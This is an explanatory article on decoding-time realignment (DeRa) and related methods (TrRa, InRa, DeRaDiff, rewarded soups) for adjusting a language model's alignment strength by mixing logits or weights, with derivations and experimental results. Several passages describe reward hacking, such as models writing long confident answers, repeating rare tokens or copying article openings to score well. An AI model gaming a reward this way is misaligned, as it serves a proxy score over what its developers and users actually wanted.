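# Decoding-time realignment (DeRa) and related ways to adjust a language model's alignment strength after training

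## How DeRa changes alignment strength without retraining

Decoding-time realignment (DeRa) adjusts how strongly a language model is aligned while it generates text, with no further training. Alignment here means training a model to give responses that people prefer, such as helpful or harmless ones. How far this training moves the model depends on a number that developers fix beforehand, and trying a different number ordinarily means training again. DeRa needs only the models from before and after alignment training. It runs both and mixes their predictions in a proportion that the operator can change at any time.

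Tianlin Liu, of the University of Basel, developed DeRa with nine co-authors during an internship at Google DeepMind. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proves that under idealised conditions the mixture equals the model that retraining would have produced, then gives an approximation of the mixture that takes little compute.

### Alignment training and its penalty

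A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The software draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until the model produces an end marker. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it.

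Pretraining on a huge collection of text teaches a model to continue text, which is not quite the same as answering. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference with the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, plant-breeding treaties and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which went through the later training stages, answers in two sentences with Bush's name and dates in office.

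The first of those stages is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model further on example answers. The resulting model is usually the reference model, which the methods below start from. Good example answers are expensive, and it is cheaper to ask people which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these comparisons to fit a reward model, which assigns a number r(x, y) to a response y to a prompt x, and then trains the language model to produce responses with higher rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no separate reward model. It trains the language model directly to raise the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, with both measured against the reference model.

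RLHF and DPO start from the same objective. Training looks for the model π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ reference model)

where the average runs over prompts and over the responses that π generates. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average, over responses from π, of log[π(y) / reference(y)]. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows quickly when π often produces responses that the reference model makes very unlikely. The coefficient β, the KL strength, is the price of moving away. A larger β therefore means *weaker* alignment, which is easy to get backwards.

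If β is too large, the model barely changes and the preference data have little effect. If β is too small, training raises the reward even if the rest of the model's behaviour gets much worse, and the reward only approximates what people wanted. In Lambert's examples of this problem, called reward hacking, models write long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, or repeat rare tokens because a quirk in the reward model gives them a high score. Liu and colleagues point to early evidence of reward hacking. Ziegler and colleagues found in 2019 that models allowed to drift further from the reference earned more reward but wrote less natural text. In a 2020 summarisation study by Stiennon and colleagues, human judges rated the summaries higher at first and then lower as optimisation of the reward continued. Lambert also describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues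 split a set of preference data in half, fitted a reward model to each half and trained against only one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other.

No formula gives the right β in advance, so developers train several models with different values, compare them and keep one. For a large model, every extra training run takes a lot of compute.

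### Why one aligned model is enough

Take a single prompt, and write p(y) for the probability that the reference model gives to response y, and r(y) for that response's reward. Among all possible distributions over responses, the one that maximises the objective is

q(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over every possible response, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a companion course, calls this the "reward-tilted reference". Each response keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. When β is large the factors are all close to 1; when β is small the best-rewarded responses take nearly everything.

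The proof starts by dividing the objective by −β, which turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average, over responses y drawn from π, of log[π(y)/p(y)] − r(y)/β. Moving the reward inside the logarithm, and multiplying and dividing by Z, turns this average into KL(π ‖ q) − log Z. The log Z term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best π is q.

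Now suppose a developer has trained at strength β and wonders what β/λ would have given, for some positive number λ. The same formula applies with the new strength in place of the old. Writing m(y) for the new optimum, and ∝ for "equal up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1":

m(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(λ · r(y)/β) = p(y) · [exp(r(y)/β)]^λ

The quantity in square brackets already appears in the formula for q. Rearranging that formula gives

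exp(r(y)/β) = Z · q(y)/p(y)

and putting this into the line above gives

m(y) ∝ p(y) · [Z · q(y)/p(y)]^λ = Z^λ · p(y)^(1−λ) · q(y)^λ

The factor Z^λ depends on the prompt but is the same for every response, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1:

m(y) = p(y)^(1−λ) · q(y)^λ / (sum of the same product over all responses)

This is a geometric mixture of the two models, meaning that their probabilities are raised to powers that sum to 1, multiplied together and rescaled. The formula no longer contains the reward or Z, so there is no need to compute Z by summing over every text the model could write. Alignment training has already stored the reward in the ratio q(y)/p(y), whose logarithm is r(y)/β minus log Z. That log-ratio is the implicit reward, and DPO uses the same identity to train without a reward model.

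Suppose the reference model gives two possible responses probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0 and 1. Training to the optimum at β = 1 gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2 × e, or about 0.60 and 0.40 after rescaling. Training to the optimum at β = 0.5 gives 0.8 and 0.2 × e², or about 0.35 and 0.65. The mixture with λ = 2 squares the β = 1 probabilities, divides them by the reference probabilities and rescales. This also gives about 0.35 and 0.65, without using the rewards.

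The mixing weight λ determines which training strength the mixture approximates. If the aligned model was trained with β = 0.1, then λ = 0.5 approximates training with β = 0.2, λ = 2 approximates 0.05, and λ = 10 approximates 0.01. At λ = 0 the mixture is the reference model, which corresponds to an infinitely strong penalty. At λ = 1 it is the aligned model, with strength β. (Liu and colleagues write that the strength there "is 1", which is a slip.) λ can also exceed 1. The exponent on the reference model then becomes negative, so the formula divides by the reference probabilities, and responses that alignment training made more likely become more likely still.

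### Mixing one token at a time

The geometric mixture still has a sum over all possible responses in its denominator, and nobody can compute that either. Liu and colleagues therefore apply the mixture to the next token instead of to the whole response, and rescale over the vocabulary at every step. In terms of logits the rule is

next-token probabilities = softmax[λ · aligned logits + (1 − λ) · reference logits]

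It follows from the definition of softmax. A token's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit, so raising probabilities to powers and multiplying them is equivalent to adding weighted logits. Each model's softmax denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. The expression inside the brackets also equals the reference logits plus λ times the difference between aligned and reference logits, so λ scales the change that alignment training made.

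Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the aligned model gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

| Token | Reference (λ = 0) | λ = 0.5 | Aligned (λ = 1) | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

For λ = 0.5, each token's weight is the square root of the product of its two probabilities. The weights are 0.316, 0.300 and 0.316, and dividing each by their sum gives the new probabilities. For λ = 2, the weight is the square of the aligned probability divided by the reference probability. These weights are 0.08, 0.30 and 1.25, and dividing each by their total of 1.63 gives the last column. The second token's probability falls at λ = 2, although both models gave it the same probability, because the third token's larger weight raises the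 total. The example also shows why DeRa mixes logits, since extending the probabilities themselves linearly to λ = 2 would give the first token a probability of −0.1.

To generate each token, the software feeds the prompt and the text so far to both models, combines their logits, applies softmax and draws a token. It appends the token and repeats these steps until it draws the end marker. Since λ affects only how the logits are combined, an operator can set it separately for each user, prompt or task.

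DeRa keeps both models in memory and runs both for every token, which Liu and colleagues say doubles memory use and decoding time compared with ordinary generation. Someone who uses DeRa only to find a good β needs the extra memory and time only during the search, and can then retrain once at the chosen value. Mixing the two models' weights instead of their logits avoids the overhead entirely but loses some quality. DeRa also needs the logits of both models over the same vocabulary. It can therefore be used with the many open-weight releases that include checkpoints from before and after alignment training, but not with a service that returns only the finished model's text.

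### How the per-token rule departs from the exact mixture

The formula for whole responses is exact when the aligned model is the true optimum, but the per-token rule is not exact even then. A small constructed example, not taken from Liu and colleagues, shows this. Every response has two tokens, and both models choose A or B as the first token with probability 0.5. After A, both models give each of two options for the second token probability 0.5. After B, the reference model gives the two options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the aligned model gives them 0.1 and 0.9.

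The two models agree on the first token, so the per-token rule gives A a probability of 0.5 at any λ. The exact mixture instead weights the four complete responses. The two that begin with A each have probability 0.25 under both models, so each keeps a weight of 0.25 at any λ, for a total of 0.5. The two that begin with B have probabilities 0.45 and 0.05 under the reference model, and 0.05 and 0.45 under the aligned one. At λ = 0.5, each gets a weight of √(0.45 × 0.05) = 0.15, for a total of 0.3, so the probability of starting with A is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. At λ = 2, their weights are about 0.006 and 4.05, so the probability of starting with A falls to about 0.11.

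One of the responses that begin with B has a high implicit reward, and the reference model seldom produces it. Stronger alignment should make that response more likely, and so raise the chance of starting with B. The per-token rule compares the models only on the current token, where they do not differ, so it leaves that chance unchanged.

In general, the exact probability of a next token is proportional to the per-token mixture multiplied by a factor that DeRa leaves out. This factor is the sum, over all continuations after that token, of reference probability to the power 1−λ times aligned probability to the power λ. It equals 1 when the two models agree about everything that follows. When they disagree, it is below 1 for λ between 0 and 1, and above 1 for λ greater than 1. In the example, it is 1 after A, while after B it is 0.6 at λ = 0.5 and about 8.1 at λ = 2. Compared with DeRa, exact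 interpolation therefore shifts probability away from tokens that lead to disagreement between the models, and exact extrapolation shifts probability toward them. If the factor is the same after every candidate token, it cancels and DeRa's step is exact. The factor has no upper limit when λ is greater than 1, which is a reason to expect larger errors in extrapolation.

The same mismatch occurs with a single model. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) wanted to sample from a model's whole-sequence probabilities raised to a power, which concentrates the output on its likeliest sequences. They proved that this differs from lowering the sampling temperature, which raises each next-token distribution to a power. In their example, the sequence *ab* has weight 0.40, *ba* and *bb* have 0.25 each, and *aa* has none. (The weights add up to 0.9, but this doesn't affect the comparison.)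 Squaring the whole-sequence weights gives 0.16 for starting with *a* and 0.125 for starting with *b*. Squaring the first-token totals reverses the order, giving 0.16 for *a* and 0.25 for *b*. *Power-SMC* (2026) attributes the difference to normalisation, because temperature sampling rescales at every token, while the power distribution rescales once, over complete sequences. DeRa's rule has the same flaw, but with two models.

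*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter with a real language model, though its example is not about alignment. The researchers gave GPT-2 the openings "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the two resulting distributions to find people who are both. They generated 200 completions and scored each one twice, once by multiplying and rescaling at every token and once by multiplying the probabilities of the complete strings. The token-by-token scores gave too much weight to bland endings such as "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan." As a check, the researchers also scored the same completions under the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". The whole-string scores correlated with that check at 0.958, and the token-by-token scores at 0.090, not statistically distinguishable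 from zero.

That result may not apply to DeRa to the same degree, because the two GPT-2 prompts call for different people, whereas a reference model and its aligned version answer the same prompt and often agree on most of the next tokens. But it shows that the approximation can fail badly even when the output is fluent. To correct the error, Chan and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo, which grows many partial responses in parallel, reweights them by how well they fit the whole-string target, and resamples. With enough partial responses, it converges on the exact mixture. Karan and Du repeatedly regenerate parts of a response and accept or reject each change. Both methods use more computation per answer. DeRa leaves the error uncorrected, which keeps its loop barely more complicated than ordinary generation.

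### When the aligned model is not the optimum

Even a perfect sampler for the geometric mixture would not reproduce retraining exactly, because q in the derivation is the optimal distribution, which real training does not find. Training is limited by what the network can represent, the amount of data and the number of steps. The log-ratio between the trained model and the reference model is therefore the scaled reward plus some training error, and λ multiplies both. Setting λ to 0.5 halves the error, and setting it to 10 makes it ten times as large. A model retrained at the new strength would have its own errors rather than a scaled version of these.

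Lambert notes that DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred response, though by less than that of the rejected one. The lost probability must shift to other responses, and some researchers suspect that it goes to kinds of text the preference data never covered. If so, a λ above 1 would raise the probability of such text further, even though its implicit reward reflects a side effect of training rather than anyone's preference.

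Reading λ as a change in training strength also assumes that alignment training used a KL penalty toward the reference model, but many recent models were trained without one. Lambert reports that GLM-5's developers removed the penalty to speed up reinforcement learning, and that Kimi's recipes from K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference model. The developers of TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they settled on β = 0. When β = 0, the imitated strength β/λ is zero for every λ. An operator can still mix the logits of such a model with those of its starting checkpoint, but λ doesn't correspond to any training run, so the operator can learn what a given setting does only by testing the output.

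## Does DeRa match a retrained model?

DeRa differs from retraining because it applies its rule one token at a time and rescales whatever errors alignment training left in the model. Only experiments can show how much these differences matter. Liu and colleagues aligned a model at β = 0.1, used DeRa to approximate other strengths, and then trained models at those strengths for comparison. They did not expect identical outputs, but choosing β only requires that DeRa and the retrained models do well and badly at the same settings.

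### Two summarisation tests

The simpler test used a reward that a few lines of code can compute. Liu and colleagues took T5-small, a small language model that they had fine-tuned to write summaries, and gave it a reward of 0 for any summary of 40 to 50 tokens and −1 for any other length. They aligned it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. As λ rose, DeRa and the retrained models earned similar rewards, and their summaries had similar distributions of length. (The paper gives these results, and the win rates below, as charts without numbers.)

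The summaries themselves got worse as λ increased, and PaLM 2, a Google model that served as judge, chose them over the SFT model's summaries less and less often. This is not surprising, because a model can earn the full reward by copying the start of the article and stopping after 45 tokens. The decline appeared in both DeRa and the retrained models, so a developer who checked quality during a DeRa sweep would have noticed the reward hacking before training a model at a low β.

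The more realistic test was summarising Reddit posts, with a reward model fitted to human preferences between summaries. Both the summariser and the reward model were versions of T5-Large. Liu and colleagues tried λ values of 0.5, 2/3, 1, 2, 5 and 10 to approximate models retrained with β from 0.2 down to 0.01. For 1,000 test posts, PaLM 2 picked the better summary from each pair, shown in random order. DeRa's win rates against the reference model and the original aligned model were close to those of the retrained models, even at λ above 1.

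The sweep also suggested that β = 0.1 was too strong a penalty, because settings above λ = 1 beat the original aligned model. The retrained models confirmed this. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test with DPO, again at β = 0.1, the DeRa results suggested that a stronger penalty would be better. The best β may therefore depend on the training method.

Liu and colleagues report a less favourable result in an appendix. They compared DeRa with the retrained models on pairwise accuracy, the share of human-labelled pairs in which a model gives the preferred summary a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one. The two scored similarly at small λ, but the gap widened as λ increased. The researchers say they expected this because DeRa approximates retraining poorly when extrapolating.

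Both results can hold because the two measures depend on different texts. Win rates depend on summaries that the models write, and two models can word their summaries quite differently and still win equally often. Pairwise accuracy depends on the probabilities of fixed texts, including some that neither model would be likely to write. DeRa's probabilities for those texts can be wrong without any visible effect on its output.

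The per-token rule also explains part of the widening. Using p for the reference model and q for the aligned model as before, DeRa gives a whole response y the log-probability

(1 − λ) · log p(y) + λ · log q(y) − (sum over tokens of log Zₜ)

where Zₜ is the number that rescales the probabilities at step t. In the exact mixture, one constant replaces the sum, so it cannot change which of two equally long summaries scores higher. DeRa's sum varies between responses. Each Zₜ equals 1 at λ = 1, and above that it grows with λ wherever the two models disagree about the next token. DeRa therefore marks down responses that pass through many points of disagreement, and does so more heavily at higher λ. Errors in the aligned model, which λ multiplies, probably add to the gap.

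The win rate is the relevant measure for choosing β by judging samples. Users who need the probabilities themselves, for instance to rank candidate answers, have less reason to trust DeRa above λ = 1.

### Rewriting arguments without inventing new ones

Liu and colleagues also tried DeRa on a task where the reference model tended to hallucinate. PaLM 2 had to rewrite a list of arguments for and against a proposal as natural prose without adding new arguments. They trained a reward model on human labels of whether a text contained hallucinations, used it to align a second PaLM 2 model at β = 0.1, and varied λ from 0.011 to 10.

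In the paper's example, the input gives one argument for letting people discharge student debt in bankruptcy and one against. At λ = 0.011, the response adds a claim that the debt falls hardest on low-income borrowers. At λ = 2, it sticks to the two arguments and still reads naturally. At λ = 5, it copies them word for word, with stray numbers and fragments of formatting in between.

This evidence is qualitative, since the paper shows sample responses but doesn't measure how often the model invents information. It also has no retrained models to compare with DeRa on this task. The samples show that λ changes the behaviour in the intended direction and that the improvement stops at some value of λ, but a developer would have to find that value by measurement.

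### Choosing a setting for Zephyr-7B

The best example of practical use is a test on Zephyr-7B, an open chat model whose developers released checkpoints from before and after DPO training at β = 0.1. Liu and colleagues ran DeRa on this pair with λ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2, and tested each setting on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions in eight subject areas. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10.

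The released model, at λ = 1, scored close to the best, so stronger alignment could raise the score only slightly. Weaker alignment, at around λ = 0.5, also scored near the peak. Alignment training often damages mathematical ability, and Liu and colleagues guessed that a model closer to the SFT checkpoint would keep more of it and converse almost as well. They retrained Zephyr at β = 0.2, the strength that DeRa approximates at λ = 0.5. The retrained model scored 7.23 on MT-Bench, against 7.37 for the original. The next table shows its results on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of six benchmarks that includes GSM8K (grade-school maths problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

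| Zephyr-7B model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU | ARC | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (before DPO) | 36.47 | 43.58 | 61.42 | 57.42 | 59.78 |
| Original, β = 0.1 | 12.74 | 57.45 | 61.07 | 62.03 | 59.23 |
| Retrained, β = 0.2 | 30.02 | 54.72 | 61.79 | 61.77 | 61.55 |

DPO had reduced the model's GSM8K score by almost two thirds. The retrained version recovered nearly three quarters of that loss and kept about four fifths of DPO's gain on TruthfulQA. The average rose only because of GSM8K; without it, the average would have fallen from 68.5 to 67.9. For most purposes, the improvement in maths is still worth the losses elsewhere, and retraining took one training run instead of one for each setting in the sweep.

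The DeRa sweep showed only that conversation quality would hardly drop at λ = 0.5. The improvement in maths was a guess until the retrained model confirmed it. The paper gives no GSM8K score for the DeRa mixture, so this case supports DeRa as a guide to retraining more than as a replacement for it.

Anyone with both the SFT and aligned checkpoints can decrease or increase the strength of alignment. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) also uses a DPO model and its SFT checkpoint to generate text, and describes tests on the open OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

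### Putting the mixture into one model

DeRa runs two models for every token, which takes a lot of compute in regular use. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) offers two ways to avoid keeping both. Training-time realignment (TrRa) starts from the reference model and trains it to match DeRa's mixed next-token probabilities at a chosen λ. The trained model takes only the usual compute to run, but its λ is fixed.

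They tested TrRa on reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. The reference model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The aligned model was DeepScaleR, which other researchers had trained from it with 3,800 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning on maths problems. "Alignment" here means training for correct answers, not for human preferences, but the mixing formula is the same. Each TrRa student needed only 200 training steps. The table gives percent accuracy on two years of the AIME mathematics competition and on the MATH-500 problem set, averaged over eight attempts at each problem.

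| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 30.00 | 19.58 | 80.23 | – |
| TrRa, λ = 0.5 | 38.33 | 28.75 | 83.70 | 17.42% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.50 | 30.41 | 85.20 | 33.86% |
| TrRa, λ = 1.5 | 41.25 | 30.83 | 85.20 | 37.48% |
| TrRa, λ = 2 | 37.50 | 28.33 | 84.98 | 42.11% |
| TrRa, λ = 5 | 31.25 | 27.50 | 83.95 | 47.83% |
| TrRa, λ = 10 | 29.58 | 25.00 | 81.58 | 50.83% |
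| λ = 2, repeated once | 29.17 | 25.00 | 81.35 | 54.63% |
| λ = 2, repeated twice | 14.58 | 15.42 | 75.93 | 60.48% |

The abstract reports a 54.63% reduction in tokens "without any performance degradation". Compared with the reference model, the student with that reduction gained 5.4 points on AIME 2025 and 1.1 on MATH-500, and fell from 30.00 to 29.17 on AIME 2024, a difference of only two attempts out of 240. But it did worse than DeepScaleR on all three benchmarks, by 8.3, 5.4 and 3.9 points. The student at λ = 1.5 seems to be a better trade-off, since it matched or beat DeepScaleR on every benchmark and used slightly fewer tokens.

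The last two rows come from repeating the procedure, with the previous student in place of the aligned model. If each student matched its teacher exactly, every repeat would double the difference in logits again, so the first would be equivalent to λ = 4 and the second to λ = 8. Yet the first repeat saved more tokens than λ = 10 did, and the second lost far more accuracy. The students probably do not reproduce their teachers exactly, and each repeat compounds the error.

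Inference-time realignment (InRa) keeps λ adjustable. It copies the model's bottom layer and places the copy before the original layers as an adapter. The copy initially passes its input through unchanged, and training modifies only this layer. During generation, the software runs the text through the model with and without the adapter and mixes the two sets of logits. This avoids storing a second full model, but it still requires a second computation and doubles the size of the cache of intermediate results for earlier tokens.

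In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained the adapter on short solutions, so that λ = 0 gave long reasoning and λ = 1 gave brief answers. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model changed abruptly between λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.75, although they describe the control as smooth. Its average AIME 2024 response shrank from 8,718 tokens to 712, and its accuracy fell from 42.92% to 11.25%. Setting λ to −0.25 pushed the model away from brief answers and raised its accuracy on all three benchmarks, including from 36.67% to 44.17% on AIME 2025.

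Adapters trained on human-style preferences showed the same trade-off as Zephyr. With Qwen2.5-7B, raising λ from 0 to 2 lowered the GSM8K score from 82.22 to 65.50. The MT-Bench score for the second turn also fell, from 7.53 at λ = 0.5 to 5.58 at λ = 2, perhaps because the preference data contained only single exchanges. Using λ = 2 for the first answer and 0.3 for the second raised the second-turn score to 7.71, which supports keeping λ adjustable within a conversation.

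### DeRa on newer models

Zhu and colleagues also ran DeRa itself, at λ = 2, on four models they had trained with DPO. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a fixed baseline model. The AlpacaEval figures below are corrected for length, because judges tend to favour longer answers. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, so the scores are not comparable with those from other judges.

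| Model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, DeRa | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, DeRa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.16 | 28.63 | 26.20 | 36.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.20 | 36.53 | 45.50 | 58.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.44 | 4.50 | 11.60 | 19.80 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.38 | 4.50 | 15.60 | 9.90 |

On the two larger models, DeRa improved on DPO by a wide margin. It also beat every InRa setting on both benchmarks, although Zhu and colleagues call the two methods comparable.

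The results for the smaller models, 1.5B and 3B, are harder to trust. Both have the same AlpacaEval scores for DeRa, 4.50 with the length correction and 4.97 without it, so at least one pair is probably a copying error. The version that Zhu and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025 repeats these scores. An earlier paper, *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2025), can't be used to check them because it reports the same SFT, DPO and adapter scores but none for DeRa. On the 1.5B model, DeRa also did worse than DPO on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, so the conclusion that it falls short of DPO there doesn't depend on AlpacaEval. On the 3B model, DeRa beat DPO on Arena-Hard but lost on MT-Bench, so an error in the AlpacaEval scores could change the conclusion.

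These experiments also allow a comparison with retraining that the paper does not make. The DPO scores for Qwen2.5-7B match those listed elsewhere in the paper for a run at β = 0.01. If DeRa used the model from that run, λ = 2 approximates training at β = 0.005. Zhu and colleagues also trained a model at β = 0.005, with the same learning rate. It scored 26.94 on AlpacaEval and 46.70 on Arena-Hard, barely more than the run at β = 0.01, while DeRa scored 36.53 and 58.00.

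DeRa did not match the retrained model here. It went much further in the same direction, and the judge rated the result well. A likely reason for the gap is that the formula assumes training reaches the optimum, but these models saw the preference data only once. If training stops well short of the optimum, halving β may hardly change where it ends up, while setting λ to 2 still doubles the change that training made. This is one model and one judge, so it does not overturn the Reddit result. But a developer who had picked β from this sweep and retrained would have done better to keep using the mixture.

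### The same idea for images

Diffusion models generate an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. Their preference training also uses a KL penalty, with the same difficulty in choosing β. *DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) applies the geometric mixture at every denoising step.

The mathematics is neater than for text. At each step, a model's prediction for the slightly cleaner image is a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with a mean and a variance. If the reference and aligned models use the same variance, multiplying powers of the two curves gives another Gaussian with that variance and with the mean

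(1 − λ) · reference mean + λ · aligned mean

The software therefore only has to average two predictions. As with text, mixing at each step only approximates mixing the distributions of finished images.

To test it, Manujith and colleagues aligned the image generator SDXL at six strengths, from β = 500 to 10,000, and used each model to imitate the other five. They generated images for 500 prompts and scored them with PickScore and HPS v2, which predict human preferences, and with CLIP, which measures how well an image fits its prompt. The table shows the average difference between the imitation's score and the score of the model trained at the target strength, as a percentage of the average score.

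| Measure | λ between 0 and 1 | λ above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.15% | 2.13% |
| HPS v2 | 0.26% | 1.39% |
| CLIP | 0.43% | 1.34% |

These percentages look tiny partly because the scores hardly vary. The six trained models had PickScores between 0.2273 and 0.2314, and without the one at β = 500, the range was only 0.0006. The average error for λ between 0 and 1 was 0.00036, more than half of that range. A developer can therefore use DeRaDiff to see that β = 500 is too low for SDXL, but not to reliably rank the other five strengths by PickScore. For example, DeRaDiff's approximation of β = 1,000 scored 0.2296, clearly below the 0.2313 of the β = 2,000 model it started from, but the model trained at β = 1,000 scored 0.2314.

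Manujith and colleagues attribute the larger errors above λ = 1 partly to the variance, which their general formula can make negative. That cannot happen when the two variances are equal, as their theorem assumes, because the mixture then has the same variance at every λ and only its mean changes. The mean lies between the two trained models' predictions when λ is between 0 and 1, but beyond both when λ is above 1. Since each step starts from the output of the last, the process can then drift towards images that neither model learned to handle.

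Interpolation can also repair a model that was aligned too strongly. Manujith and colleagues took SDXL models with signs of reward hacking, such as exaggerated contrast and colour, and interpolated them towards the reference model to imitate β = 2,000. They compared the resulting images with those of a model trained at that strength, using the Fréchet inception distance, a statistical distance between two sets of images. The distance fell from 72.98 to 50.71 for β = 250, the worst case, from 61.61 to 47.13 for β = 500, and only from 50.04 to 48.43 for β = 750, the mildest case. Two batches of images from the same model would also differ somewhat, but the paper gives no figure for that, so it is unclear how much of the remaining distance reflects a real difference between the models.

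Each SDXL alignment run took about 336 GPU-hours. Retraining at ten strengths would take about 3,360 GPU-hours, whereas DeRaDiff needs one run plus the compute to generate test images with two models. If the developer then retrains at the chosen strength, the total is about a fifth of what retraining at all ten would take.

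## Averaging and extending model weights

DeRa keeps two models in memory because it mixes their logits. An alternative is to mix their weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. If the two models have the same architecture, averaging each weight in one with the matching weight in the other produces a single model that takes no more memory or compute to run than either original.

A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so averaging the weights of two models may not produce a useful model. It generally fails for networks trained separately from scratch. It works much better when both models started from the same pretrained weights, because fine-tuning then moves the weights only a short distance.

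Wortsman and colleagues introduced model soups in 2022. Developers often fine-tune a model many times with different settings, keep the best version and discard the rest. A model soup instead averages the versions' weights, usually equally. The versions share a training objective, so averaging mostly cancels the quirks of individual runs, and the resulting model tends to be more accurate and more robust on unfamiliar data.

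### One model for each reward

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, trained each model on a different reward and mixed them in unequal shares. Suppose there are N models with weights θ₁ to θ_N, and shares s₁ to s_N that are never negative and add up to 1. The soup is

s₁θ₁ + s₂θ₂ + … + s_Nθ_N

A developer can try many combinations of shares on a validation set and pick the one that suits a particular user, without further training.

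The method depends on two working hypotheses. Linear mode connectivity means that the soup does at least as well on every reward as the weighted average of its ingredients' scores:

R_k(s₁θ₁ + … + s_Nθ_N) ≥ s₁R_k(θ₁) + … + s_N R_k(θ_N), for every reward R_k and every choice of shares

If two models score 10 and 4 on some reward, an equal mixture of their weights should score at least 7. Rame and colleagues' other hypothesis is that the set of all soups, {s₁θ₁ + … + s_Nθ_N}, covers every Pareto-optimal trade-off. A model is Pareto optimal if no other model can improve one reward without lowering another. Nobody knows the best possible trade-offs, so they compare soups with models from the same training procedure.

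For their main language test, they used PPO to train two summarisers from an instruction-tuned LLaMA-7b. One reward model favoured completeness and the other faithfulness to the source. The standard alternative is to train on a mixed reward, (1 − μ)R₁ + μR₂, with a new run for every value of μ. They compared the two approaches by hypervolume, here the area between the trade-offs that a method achieves and an ideal point, so lower is better. The soups needed only two training runs, yet they came close to the mixed-reward models on Reuters news (0.367 against 0.340) and were slightly ahead on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186).

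One news story was about mobs in Malawi killing people they suspected of being vampires. The completeness model's summary covered the killings and the no-go zones declared by the UN and the US embassy, but reached the length limit mid-sentence. The faithfulness model wrote only "Malawi vigilante violence has caused widespread panic and death." As the average shifted from the completeness model toward the faithfulness model, the summaries generally lost detail but stayed grammatical.

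Soups do less well when the rewards conflict. In an image-generation test, Rame and colleagues combined two measures of beauty with a detector of unsafe images, which tended to give poor-quality images better safety scores. Training on the mixed reward beat the soup on all three. Their theory may explain this result. If each reward falls off quadratically as the weights move away from its own optimum, the loss from using a soup depends on M, the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures along any weight. For two symmetric rewards given equal preference, their bound limits the loss to at most about 3% of the gap between the specialists when M = 2, and 17% when M = 10.

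A rewarded soup trades one reward against another, while DeRa trades a single reward against closeness to the reference model. In the soup's summarisation test, both models had trained with the same KL penalty. If a reward model gives wordy answers higher scores, lowering λ in DeRa reduces the wordiness but also weakens all the other effects of training on that reward. A soup can instead shift towards a second reward that penalises wordiness, if a model has been trained on it. In an image-captioning test, Rame and colleagues also averaged their specialists with the starting model, which is closer to what DeRa does, but these averages covered only a small part of the range between the two rewards.

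### When weights and logits give the same answer

Averaging a reference model with its aligned version is still a natural way to imitate DeRa cheaply. Write θ₀ for the reference weights, θ₁ for the aligned weights and d for the difference θ₁ − θ₀. The mixed weights are θ₀ + λd. For any one logit, a Taylor expansion around θ₀ gives

logit of the mixed weights ≈ logit(θ₀) + λa + ½λ²c

Here a is the slope of the logit along the line from θ₀ to θ₁, and c is its curvature. DeRa instead takes the two models' logits and mixes those, which gives

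mixed logits ≈ logit(θ₀) + λ(a + ½c) = logit(θ₀) + λa + ½λc

The two agree to first order and differ by about ½λ(λ − 1)c. Rame and colleagues prove a similar result for interpolation in general, with an error proportional to the squared distance between the models.

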